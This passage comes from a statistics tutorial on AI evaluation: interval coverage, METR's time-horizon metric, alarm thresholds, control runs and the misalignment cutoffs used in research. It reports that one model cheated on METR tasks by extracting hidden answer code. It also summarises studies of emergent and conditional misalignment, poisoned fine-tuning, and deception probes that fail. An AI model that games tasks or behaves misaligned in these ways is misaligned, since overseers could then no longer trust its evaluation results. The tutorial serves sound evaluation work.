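Comparing two models on the same questions causes a similar problem. Suppose both models answer 50 questions, and model A alone is right on four of them, while model B is never right when A is wrong. The bootstrap interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 2 to 16 points, so A appears significantly better, but no resample can contain a question that favours B because the data contain none. A sign-flip test gives a two-sided p-value of 2/16, or 12.5%, because four disagreements between equally good models would all favour the same model that often.

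The Bonett–Price interval corrects for this by adding one imaginary disagreement in each direction. With n questions, a that only A gets right and b that only B gets right, it takes x = (a + 1)/(n + 2) and y = (b + 1)/(n + 2), and the interval is

x − y ± 1.96 × √((x + y − (x − y)²)/(n + 2))

For the 50 questions it runs from −1.3 to 16.7 points and includes zero.

Two simulation studies measured the *coverage* of such intervals, which is how often they contain the true value. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and repeated the whole procedure five times. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal-approximation interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, with 10,000 resamples per test, also fell well below its nominal coverage.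 Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well even on the small tests.

Bootstrap intervals also contained the true value too rarely for the F1 score, a classifier metric that combines false positives and false negatives. The Bayesian alternative is nearly as flexible for metrics of this kind. The evaluator adds one to each of the four counts (true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives), draws thousands of sets of plausible rates from the Dirichlet distribution with those totals as parameters, and recalculates the metric for each set. Adding one gives any outcome missing from the data a nonzero rate. The same procedure works for any metric that depends only on how many answers fall into each of a few categories.

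For questions in clusters, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size. However, in most of their main experiments, the researchers drew the true values from the same prior that the Bayesian analysis assumed, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage. When they tried mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation, which is a reassuring but weaker result.

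Arawjo ran a broader set of simulations in September 2026, with tests of 15 to 100 items and both invented data and samples from real benchmarks. The invented pass rates ranged from 2% to 98%. The coverage of the plain bootstrap for yes-or-no data was as follows:

| Items | One pass rate, invented data | One pass rate, real benchmarks | Difference between two models, invented data | Difference between two models, real benchmarks |
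|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 85.5% | 62.9% | 83.0% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 90.9% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| 50 | 87.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% | 93.5% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 95.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |

On the synthetic data for two models, none of the five bootstrap variants reached 95% coverage, even at 100 items. Coverage ranged from 85.6% to 91.5%, and three of the four more elaborate variants did worse than the plain one. But on samples from real benchmarks, the plain bootstrap had acceptable coverage at 100 items. The synthetic cases deliberately include extremes, such as pairs of models where nearly all the disagreements favour the same model. A safety test with rare failures probably resembles those extremes more than an ordinary benchmark does.

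A bootstrap with low coverage can still raise few false alarms. When the two models were equally good, the plain bootstrap wrongly found a difference only 2.3% of the time on average, so its intervals missed the true difference mostly when one model really was better. The Bayesian bootstrap, a variant that gives each item a random weight instead of redrawing items, raised false alarms 27.9% of the time. Its weights are never zero, so even one item on which the models disagree can produce an interval that excludes zero.

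Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo both recommend the Wilson interval for a single pass rate, although Bowyer and colleagues also accept a Bayesian one. They disagree about comparing two models on the same yes-or-no questions, where Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of the paired answers and Arawjo recommends Bonett–Price. In Arawjo's simulations:

| | Bonett–Price | Bayesian paired model |
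|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Lowest coverage in any setting | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Power | 20.4% | 24.4% |

The difference in lowest coverage is weak evidence because each setting had only 300 simulated tests, which gives a coverage near 90% a standard error of 1.7 points. Both methods kept false alarms below 5%, and the Bayesian method detected slightly more real differences. A better argument for Bonett–Price is that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, according to Arawjo. With fewer items, either method is reasonable.

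Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The evidence supports this for yes-or-no data, but the plain bootstrap did much better for differences between continuous scores, where its coverage rose from 91.7% at 15 items to 94.5% at 100. Arawjo studied only averages, so an evaluator with a worst-of-five metric can't assume these figures apply.

### Maxima and other extremes

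If the metric is the severity of the worst of n answers, the bootstrap fails even when n is large. A resample contains the worst answer with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 67% for five answers and approaches 63% as n grows. The metric therefore equals its observed value in about 63% of resamples and is lower in the rest. In a fresh evaluation of the same size, however, the worst answer would be more severe than the observed one about half the time, if severity is on a continuous scale. The spread of the resamples is therefore a poor estimate of the metric's uncertainty.

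The bootstrap works for the average of many worst-of-five scores if the evaluator resamples scenarios and keeps each scenario's five answers together. Resampling the answers as well would bias the metric. In the scenario where the new version's severities were 2, 7, 1, 3 and 2, the highest severity in a resample averages 5.6 instead of 7. The old version's severities were 1, 2, 0, 3 and 2, and their highest averages 2.7 instead of 3. The difference between the versions shrinks from 4 to about 2.9.

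Subsampling avoids this by drawing fewer answers than the data contain, without replacement. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 answers and wants to know how the severity of the worst answer in a sample of 50 varies. A random subset of 50 behaves like a fresh sample of 50, and it contains the most severe of the 1,000 answers only 5% of the time. The subsets overlap, so the data provide only about as much information as 20 separate groups of 50.

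Subsampling can also estimate the uncertainty of a metric on the full dataset, but the evaluator must know how fast the spread shrinks as the sample grows. For an average, the evaluator divides the spread among subsets of 100 by √10 to estimate the spread for 1,000 items. For a maximum, the rate depends on the tail of the distribution, which is usually unknown. The subsets must also be small compared with the dataset but large enough that the metric behaves much as it does on the full dataset.

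The worst observed answer gives an exact bound on how often future answers will be worse, without a model of the tail. If the worst of 30 independent answers has a severity of 7, then with 95% confidence, at most 9.5% of future answers would be worse than 7. The calculation is the same as for no failures in 30 answers, and it doesn't bound how severe the worse answers would be.

To estimate how bad they might be, statisticians use *extreme-value models*. The evaluator picks a high cutoff u, finds the share q of values above it and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it:

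probability of a value above u + y = q × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins. Mathematicians have proved that, under broad conditions, excesses over a high enough cutoff approximately follow this curve, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

In an invented example, an AI agent with access to a bank account makes 1,000 independent purchases, and 50 of them waste more than $100. The fit gives σ = 40 and ξ = 0.2, so the estimated chance of wasting more than $500 on one purchase is 0.05 × 3⁻⁵, or about one in 4,900. But with only 50 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.17, so ξ could easily be zero, which would make the tail exponential. An exponential tail with the same average excess of $50 gives a chance of about one in 60,000. The evaluator should therefore report the range of estimates consistent with the data.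 The model suits amounts of money better than severity scores, which take only a few values and stop at 10.

### Boundaries and duplicates

The bootstrap can fail when a metric can't go below a fixed value. Suppose a safety metric counts only deterioration, so it equals the average increase in severity, or zero if severity fell. If two versions are equally safe, the metric is zero in about half of all evaluations. But if the measured increase is one standard error above zero, only 16% of resamples give zero, and if it is one standard error below, 84% do. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because the measured increase varies by about one standard error at any sample size. The remedy is to find an interval for the difference in average severity, which can be negative, and then replace any negative endpoint with zero.

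Metrics that add up the sizes of errors have a related problem. With 200 items in ten bins, random variation alone gives a perfectly calibrated detector an expected calibration error of about 0.07. Resampling those items adds a second round of random variation, so the resampled values average about 0.10. A percentile interval is then too high and may exclude the true value of zero. To test whether a detector is calibrated, it is better to simulate labels from the detector's own probabilities, as Guo, Deng and colleagues did for the commercial model Jev.

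Repeated items can also interfere with a metric's calculation, as they do for the network-similarity score based on shared nearest neighbours. In a bootstrap resample, each input has on average about one exact copy, which is a nearest neighbour in both networks. With ten neighbours and 1,001 inputs, unrelated networks would normally score about 1%, but in the resamples they score about 10%. Subsampling inputs without replacement avoids the copies, but the chance value then has to be recalculated for the smaller number of inputs.

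### METR's time horizon

The best-known custom metric with a bootstrap interval is probably the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, so the model may finish them faster or slower than a person would.

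METR (2026) described the calculation in a note published in March. The test has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of related tasks. Each task has a length, which is how long a skilled person takes, and each model usually attempts it eight times. The analysis then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon (the length at which the probability of success is one half), and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about a tenth of h when β is 0.6. The fit weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate.

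METR computes the interval by resampling families, then tasks within the drawn families, then attempts at each drawn task, and refitting the curve each time. Resampling families lets the interval reflect the possibility that a different selection of tasks would have given a different result. Resampling families alone would capture most of the variation within them, so the other two steps probably make the interval slightly too wide.

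In January, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end is 2.3 times the estimate and the lower end is about half of it. The interval is lopsided partly because the test has few long tasks, so the data constrain the upper end less than the lower end.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, has an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. No task in the test is longer than 30 hours, so the upper end depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the data. METR added this model to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, and the page has since carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

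The bootstrap repeats the same analysis on every resample, so it can't reveal an error in the analysis. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on β² that made the curves too shallow. A shallower curve through a strong model's successes on short tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the effect of the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The bootstrap intervals didn't reflect this error because the fit to every resample included the same penalty.

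Other choices have larger effects, as METR showed for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard analysis | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Noise in the task lengths removed (rough estimate) | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that are not public | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, extra successes counterintuitively lower the score. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks. The standard curve assigns such failures almost no probability, so fitting them makes it shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% sooner.

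The third row concerns task lengths, which the bootstrap treats as known. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When no human time is available, a researcher estimates the length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR can't rule out that correcting for this would reduce those horizons by anywhere from 0% to 60%.

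The METR researcher who ran these analyses found that reasonable alternatives mostly stay inside the published intervals, but still considers task selection the main source of uncertainty. The bootstrap accounts for that uncertainty as long as the existing task families resemble the ones METR might have chosen instead. It can't show how a model would do on other kinds of work. In a separate note on the metric's limitations, one of the original study's main authors (METR, 2026) wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

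The intervals can also make comparisons between models look less certain than they are. METR calculates them separately for each model, but the models attempt mostly the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection of tasks lowers all the horizons together. To compare two models, an evaluator should use the same families and tasks for both in each resample and calculate the ratio of their horizons. The interval for that ratio may exclude one even when the two models' separate intervals overlap.

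The scoring rules are another choice that every resample inherits. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
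|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. The first interval is much narrower, but it covers only the uncertainty that remains once cheating counts as failure, and the third estimate lies far outside it. METR considered none of the three results robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

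## Setting a threshold, and what goes wrong with ad hoc cutoffs

An interval shows how precisely an evaluation measured something, but decisions such as whether to release a model are usually yes or no, so the evaluator needs a threshold. Two kinds of threshold are easy to confuse. The *significance threshold* is the metric value above which the test rejects chance at the nominal level. It is calculated from the null distribution and moves closer to the chance value as the sample grows. The *threshold of concern* is the metric value above which a result matters in practice, whatever its p-value. The evaluator sets it based on the consequences, such as how many users a failure would harm, so it doesn't depend on sample size.

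### Passing one threshold but not the other

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, meaning that it trains the model further on a narrow set of examples. The developer decides beforehand that an increase of 2 percentage points in harmful answers would be a concern. Here are four invented results:

| Harmful answers before and after | Answers per model | Increase in points (95% interval) | Significant? | Estimate above concern? |
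|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 8% | 1,000 | 5 (3.0 to 7.0) | Yes | Yes |
| 3% and 3.5% | 20,000 | 0.5 (0.15 to 0.85) | Yes | No |
| 3% and 8% | 100 | 5 (−1.3 to 11.3) | No | Yes |
| 3% and 4% | 100 | 1 (−4.1 to 6.1) | No | No |

The 5-point increase with 1,000 answers is a clear warning, because the whole interval lies above 2 points. The half-point increase is real but too small to matter by the developer's standard. The 5-point increase with 100 answers could be chance or a serious problem, so the developer should collect more answers before deciding.

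The last result appears to pass on both counts, but its interval extends to 6.1 points, about three times the 2-point threshold of concern, so the developer cannot rule out a 2-point increase. With 5,000 answers per model and rates of 3% and 3.2%, the interval would run from −0.5 to 0.9 points, and the developer could rule out an increase of that size.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compares ways to repair a model after harmful fine-tuning, and one of its results is significant but small. By one judge's scores, training on corrected answers and training on clean answers to other prompts differed by 0.6 points, with a p-value of 0.03 and an interval from 0.1 to 1.0. With that judge's tolerance of 4.7 points, the two methods would pass an ordinary equivalence test. But the study also required the difference not to be significant, so it claimed equivalence only under its two other judges. This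 extra condition is cautious, but it perversely makes practical equivalence harder to show with more data, because any tiny difference becomes significant in a large enough sample.

### What false alarms and misses cost

The usual 5% nominal level takes no account of what a mistake costs. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 models, of which 10 have a dangerous flaw that raises the metric by two standard errors. A false alarm costs one week of extra work and a miss costs the equivalent of 20 weeks. If the metric follows a normal distribution, a one-sided test gives these average results:

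| Nominal level | False alarms among 90 sound models | Misses among 10 flawed models | Total cost in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 6.3 | 126 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 3.6 | 77 |
| 20% | 18 | 1.2 | 43 |
| 27% | 24.3 | 0.8 | 41 |

The cheapest level is about 27%. In general, the cheapest cutoff lies

d/2 + ln(R)/d

standard errors above the chance value. Here d is the size of the flaw's effect in standard errors, and R is the number of sound models times the cost of a false alarm, divided by the number of flawed models times the cost of a miss. In the example, R is (90 × 1)/(10 × 20) = 0.45, so the cutoff is 0.6 standard errors. If both mistakes cost the same, R is 9 and the cheapest level falls to 1.8%. Nobody knows these inputs exactly, but rough guesses are often enough to show that 5% is much too strict or too lenient.

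A lenient level is more acceptable if an alarm only triggers a larger test. Suppose the laboratory tests at 20%, then retests each flagged model at 5% with four times as much fresh data, which halves the standard error. About 27 of the 100 models need the second test. The combined false-alarm rate is 20% × 5% = 1%, and the procedure catches 87% of the flawed models, compared with 37% for the single test at 1%.

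Safety researchers disagree about whether to demand strong evidence at all. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) criticise studies that attribute human-like failings such as deception to models on thin evidence. They also consider the opposing argument that waiting for proof is unwise when a miss could be catastrophic, and that calls for more evidence have delayed regulation before, as with tobacco. They answer that weak evidence can justify monitoring and further tests as long as nobody describes it as settled. This seems right, and an evaluator can easily follow it by reporting the p-value itself and setting the threshold for action according to the consequences of a false alarm or a miss.

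### Why a non-significant result does not show safety

In the example with 100 models, the 5% test clears 85.5 sound models and 3.6 flawed ones on average, so about 4% of the cleared models are flawed, compared with 10% of all models before the test. Passing is evidence of safety, but how strong that evidence is depends on the test's power. If the power were very low, close to 10% of the cleared models would still be flawed.

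As in an equivalence test, the evaluator must reject the unfavourable claim to show that a model is acceptable. Here, that claim is that the failure rate is above the threshold of concern. If the threshold is 1%, rejecting the claim at the 5% level takes 299 independent harmless answers in a row.

Even that covers only prompts like the ones in the test. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no misaligned answers to eight standard test questions, each sampled 100 times. But when they changed the setting of one question about boredom from a road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. More answers to the standard questions would have made the pass look more convincing without testing for this failure.

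### Setting a threshold from control runs

A control run is a run of the full evaluation on a system known to lack the property being tested for. If an evaluator has n control runs and raises an alarm when a new run scores higher than all of them, the false-alarm rate is 1/(n + 1), because every rank is equally likely when the new system also lacks the property. A 5% false-alarm rate requires 19 control runs, and a 1% rate requires 99. With more runs, the evaluator can use a lower-ranked one as the cutoff. For example, using the tenth largest of 999 control scores gives a false-alarm rate of 10/1,000, which is also 1%.

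These rates are averages over all the sets of control runs the evaluator might have collected. The cutoff from any one set has its own false-alarm rate, which may be higher or lower than the average. If the cutoff is the largest of n control scores, its rate exceeds x when all n scores fall below the top fraction x of the null distribution, which happens with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. With 19 controls, the rate has a 38% chance of exceeding 5%. If the cutoff is the k-th largest score, its rate exceeds x when fewer than k scores fall in the top fraction x, and the binomial distribution gives the probability.

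| Control runs | Cutoff | Average false-alarm rate | Rate that a particular cutoff has a 5% chance of exceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest | 5% | 14.6% |
| 99 | Fifth largest | 5% | 9.0% |
| 999 | Fiftieth largest | 5% | 6.2% |
| 99 | Largest | 1% | 3.0% |
| 999 | Tenth largest | 1% | 1.6% |

For a single test of a single system, the average is the relevant figure, and 19 control runs are enough for a valid test at 5%. But a company that sets a cutoff once and applies it to millions of conversations gets the rate of that particular cutoff, not the average, so it should use the last column.

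The same reasoning applies to a cutoff someone else chose. If it raises no alarms in 100 fresh control runs, the 95% upper confidence limit for its false-alarm rate is still about 3%.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, give a looser guarantee. Their detector learns what a model's internal activity looks like on safe text and scores new inputs by how unusual their activity is. They propose setting the cutoff so that a share q of m held-out safe examples exceed it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false-alarm rate is then at most

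q + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.043. An evaluator aiming for a 1% rate can therefore guarantee only that the rate is at most 5.3%, compared with 1.6% from the ranking argument. Reducing the margin to 0.6 percentage points with this formula would take about 51,000 examples.

The formula is loose because it bounds the error at every possible cutoff at once. This is useful if the evaluator wants to see all the control scores before choosing a target rate. If the target is fixed in advance, the ranking argument is better. Chen and colleagues offer the formula for future deployments but did not use it to set a cutoff in their own experiments.

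Both methods assume that the control runs are independent and that they resemble the new run in everything except the property being tested for. Running a single control model 999 times shows how much that model's results vary, but not how much models without the property differ from each other.

Controlling the false-alarm rate also doesn't determine how many real cases the detector misses. On average over three kinds of unsafe text, one version of Chen and colleagues' detector ranked a random unsafe input above a random safe one 93.7% of the time for a Llama model and 91.4% for a Ministral model. But with the cutoff set to flag 5% of safe inputs, it caught only 46% of unsafe inputs for Llama and 68% for Ministral. The ranking figure summarises performance over all cutoffs, so it can be higher for the model on which the detector catches fewer unsafe inputs at the cutoff in use.

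### "Three standard deviations"

A common shortcut is to raise an alarm when a result is more than three standard deviations above the average of the controls. If the null distribution is normal, the false alarm rate is 0.135%. If it is exponential, with many small values and a long upper tail, the rate is 1.8%, about 14 times as high. If the evaluator knows only that the mean and standard deviation are correct, the rate can be as high as 10%.

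With a custom metric, the cutoff can also be too high for any result to reach. If the worst-of-five severity on a scale from 0 to 10 averages 4 in the control runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5, a cutoff three standard deviations above the mean is 11.5.

Few evaluators know the null distribution's mean and standard deviation, either. Estimating both from a few control runs raises the false-alarm rate even if the distribution is exactly normal. The rate averages 0.9% with ten runs and 2.6% with five.

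The shortcut is popular because reaching an average false-alarm rate of 0.135% without assuming a distribution takes 740 control runs. An evaluator with only ten can either accept a higher rate, such as 1/11 (9%) when the threshold is the highest of the ten values, or assume a distribution and say so. Plotting ten values will reveal gross skewness, but it can't confirm the shape of the extreme tail, which determines the rate.

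### Cutoffs in the wrong place

A cutoff has a known false-alarm rate only for data like those that produced it. If an evaluator places the cutoff just above the highest of 20 harmless conversations and then reports the false-alarm rate on those 20, the answer is zero by construction. On fresh conversations, the average rate would be 1/21, or 4.8%. (Trying many cutoffs and keeping the best makes matters worse, and the correction for that comes in the next section.)

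Applying the cutoff to new material can cause far larger errors. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that their detector had not seen in training. Before they adjusted the scores, the false-alarm rate on harmless text was between 12% and 92%. For three of the six models, unsafe inputs tended to score lower than harmless ones, so no single cutoff could have worked. After the researchers adjusted the scores using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, the rate fell to 4.1% or less. Small labeled samples from the new setting can therefore correct such a detector's scores.

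Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception in a Llama model. They wrote conversations in which the model says something false without trying to fool anyone, for example by being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only" or reciting a character's lie as an actor. On these three sets and one other, each probe wrongly flagged 87% to 100% of the answers. When the model played a medieval peasant with outdated beliefs, one probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other flagged 4%.

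A higher cutoff would reduce these false alarms, but it would also miss any real lies with similar scores. The problem may therefore be the probes more than their cutoffs. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare the scores of honest and deceptive answers in the new setting.

### Splitting a continuous score

Many evaluations give each answer a score and then count the answers on one side of a cutoff. This discards the distance from the cutoff, which can create a difference or hide one. In this invented example, a judge scores five answers from each of four models from 0 (harmful) to 100 (aligned), and the evaluator counts scores below 30 as misaligned:

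| Model | Scores | Average | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31, 32, 33, 85, 90 | 54.2 | 0 of 5 |
| B | 27, 28, 29, 90, 97 | 54.2 | 3 of 5 |
| C | 10, 80, 85, 90, 95 | 72 | 1 of 5 |
| D | 10, 35, 35, 40, 45 | 33 | 1 of 5 |

Models A and B have the same average, and no pair of low answers differs by more than six points, but B appears far more misaligned. With 500 answers in the same proportions, the difference in misalignment rates would be highly significant. Models C and D have the same misalignment rate, although most of D's answers are much worse.

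Splitting usually reduces power as well. If scores follow a normal distribution and fine-tuning shifts all of them slightly, a split at the median keeps 64% of the information about the shift. A split at the 5th percentile keeps 22%, so the evaluator needs about 4.5 times as many answers for the same power.

The opposite is true when the change affects only a few answers. Suppose scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and fine-tuning makes 2% of the answers so bad that they score 0. With 1,000 answers per model, the average falls by 1.6 points, which is 2.8 standard errors. But the count of answers below 30 rises from 0 to 20, a split that would occur by chance about once in a million times. Counting is therefore often the right choice in safety work, where one disastrous answer matters more than many slightly worse ones. The cutoff should then mark a real change in consequences,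 such as the point at which following the advice would injure someone.

### The cutoffs of 30 and 50 in emergent misalignment

The best-known cutoffs of this kind come from research on *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A judge scored each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was above 50.

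*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that a judge may give gibberish a low alignment score, so without a coherence cutoff a model could seem more misaligned merely because its writing got worse.

The specific numbers are harder to justify, and later papers have mostly taken them from earlier work. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) refers to them as established thresholds. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues also use them in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), but describe them as design choices rather than properties of the phenomenon. On their coherence scale, 50 means a partly meaningful but confused answer, which is a natural place for a cutoff. On their behaviour scale, 50 means a partial case of bad behaviour, and 30 has no description of its own.

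Discarding incoherent answers also changes the denominator of the misalignment rate. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 coherent answers are harmful. After some change to the model, only 40 answers are coherent, and 8 of those are harmful. The misalignment rate rises from 10% to 20%, although the model produces fewer coherent harmful answers. In practice, Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the share of coherent answers by 26.5 percentage points for one of their eight models. Evaluators should report the number of discarded answers alongside the rate.

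Papers that claim to use the same cutoffs don't always treat scores exactly at a cutoff the same way. Domingues and colleagues and *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* require a coherence score above 50, while *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also accepts exactly 50. This matters because judges often give round numbers, which can fall exactly on a cutoff. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same set of answers, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge and on whether scores exactly at a cutoff counted.

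The same cutoff can also fall at very different points in two judges' score distributions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of answers either 0 or 10 on a ten-point scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only 39% of answers those scores. Moving a cutoff from 3 to 4 would therefore affect few of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts but possibly many of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

### Varying the cutoff openly

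A *threshold sensitivity analysis* recalculates the result at several cutoffs. Domingues and colleagues ranked eight models by how much eight kinds of bad behaviour increased after fine-tuning, as a share of the largest possible increase. They tried 15 combinations of cutoffs, with coherence cutoffs of 30, 50 and 70 and behaviour cutoffs from 10 to 50. The order of the models hardly changed. The lowest rank correlation with the standard order was 0.976, equivalent to a single swap of two neighbouring models, and all the swaps involved four models with similar scores.

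The sizes of the increases were fairly stable too. For seven of the models, their standard deviation across the 15 combinations was between 3% and 12% of the average. (The eighth model barely changed under fine-tuning, so a percentage means little for it.)

Differences between the two analyses may explain why this seems to conflict with the wide range that Gupta and colleagues found. Domingues and colleagues kept their judges fixed and averaged over all the scores a judge might give, weighted by probability, instead of taking a single score. This averaging probably leaves few answers exactly at a cutoff. They also measured changes from each model's starting point, so if a cutoff raises the rate both before and after fine-tuning, its effect partly cancels out. The order of models may therefore be robust even when a single published rate is not.

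*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows why the size of an effect needs checking as well as its direction. In its emergent misalignment experiments, a further round of consistency training reduced the misalignment rate. The paper recalculated the reduction with alignment cutoffs of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 across 75 training runs. The direction was the same in more than 96% of runs at every cutoff, and the paper concludes that the finding doesn't depend on the cutoff.

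That is true of the direction, but the average reduction grew from 1.6 points at a cutoff of 20 to 6.7 points at 40. The extra 5.1 points, about three-quarters of the reduction at the higher cutoff, come from a fall in the share of borderline answers, those scoring between 20 and 40, as the paper points out. The 1.6-point figure is more relevant to a reader who cares mainly about the worst answers.

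### Calling a model "dangerous" above 6%

A cutoff on the final rate needs as much justification as the cutoffs on individual answers. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 questions to test copies of a model saved during fine-tuning, and labels a copy dangerous if more than 6% of its scoreable answers are misaligned. The paper's justification is that 6% lies between the original model's noise floor of about 1.4% and the level of about 8% at which misalignment becomes conspicuous.

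The 6% cutoff therefore serves as both a significance threshold and a threshold of concern. If all 72 answers are scoreable and independent, 1.4% is one misaligned answer and "more than 6%" means at least five. A model with a true rate of 1.4% gives at least five in only 0.3% of tests, so the cutoff is a strict test against the noise floor. But a model with a true rate of 8% gives at least five in 69% of tests, so nearly a third of tests would miss a model that the evaluation is meant to catch.

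The label also depends on how many answers are discarded. The researchers chose their training settings with a discard rate of about 20% in mind. At that rate, 58 answers would remain, four misaligned ones would be enough for the label, and the false-alarm rate at the noise floor would be 0.9%.

The choice of control is also a problem, because the noise floor comes from the original model and any fine-tuning may change a model's answers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but unusual material. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological themes. A model with a true rate of 5.9% would get the "dangerous" label in about 42% of tests with 72 questions. The 42% figure is only an illustration, because the two papers use different models, questions and scoring.

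Those labels would be false alarms if the claim is that harmful training data made the model misaligned, because harmless data had the same effect. But the cause is irrelevant if the claim is that the model gives too many harmful answers to release, and in that case the labels may be right.

The type of harmless training also matters. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned control models on the same prompts as the misaligned ones but with good answers, and these controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. An evaluator needs controls like these to attribute bad behaviour to the content of the answers, and controls like those of Gupta and colleagues to show that the effect exceeds what odd training data alone would cause.

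### The case for conventional cutoffs

Despite these problems, a shared cutoff has advantages over choosing a new one for each study. If each paper on emergent misalignment used its own alignment cutoff, readers could not tell whether two rates differed because of the models or because of the cutoffs. Keeping an existing cutoff such as 30, even if it is arbitrary, also prevents authors from tuning the cutoff to their new data to make a result look better.

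A new cutoff can offer the same protection if the evaluator fixes it in advance. *Correct, Don't Delete* did this when it replaced its main judge. It required the new judge's scores to have a correlation of at least 0.9 with the old judge's and not to reverse the direction of any main comparison in a first batch of results. The correlation was 0.95. Whether 0.9 is high enough is debatable, but the researchers did not choose it to fit the result.

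Scores are comparable only up to a point, however, because the same number may not mean the same thing on two judges' scales. Gupta and colleagues therefore propose a checklist for authors to report the cutoff, whether a score exactly at the cutoff counts, and how they combined several scores into one.

The evaluator can combine the convention with the sensitivity analysis by using the conventional cutoff for the headline result, saving the raw scores and recalculating at other cutoffs. Recalculating takes almost no extra work because the judge doesn't have to score anything again. If the evaluator also publishes the raw scores, readers can try their own cutoffs.

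Sometimes looking at the values is enough to set a threshold. Domingues and colleagues flag a model if fine-tuning lowers its general capability by more than 5 points, since a less capable model can seem misaligned when it is only making mistakes. They give no particular reason for choosing 5, but any cutoff between 1.7 and 5.8 would have flagged the same two models. Those two lost 6.7 and 5.9 points, and none of the others lost more than 1.7.

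## Correcting for searches over layers, prompts, metrics and stopping times

The thresholds so far apply to a single comparison chosen in advance. If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 tests, it is 99.4%. A search of this kind across fMRI voxels found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Evaluators of AI systems can search just as widely, because trying another layer, prompt or metric often takes only minutes.

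### Correcting a list of p-values

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. The simplest way to keep it at or below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is 1% or lower. Holm's method, from 1979, gives the same guarantee and sometimes rejects more null hypotheses.

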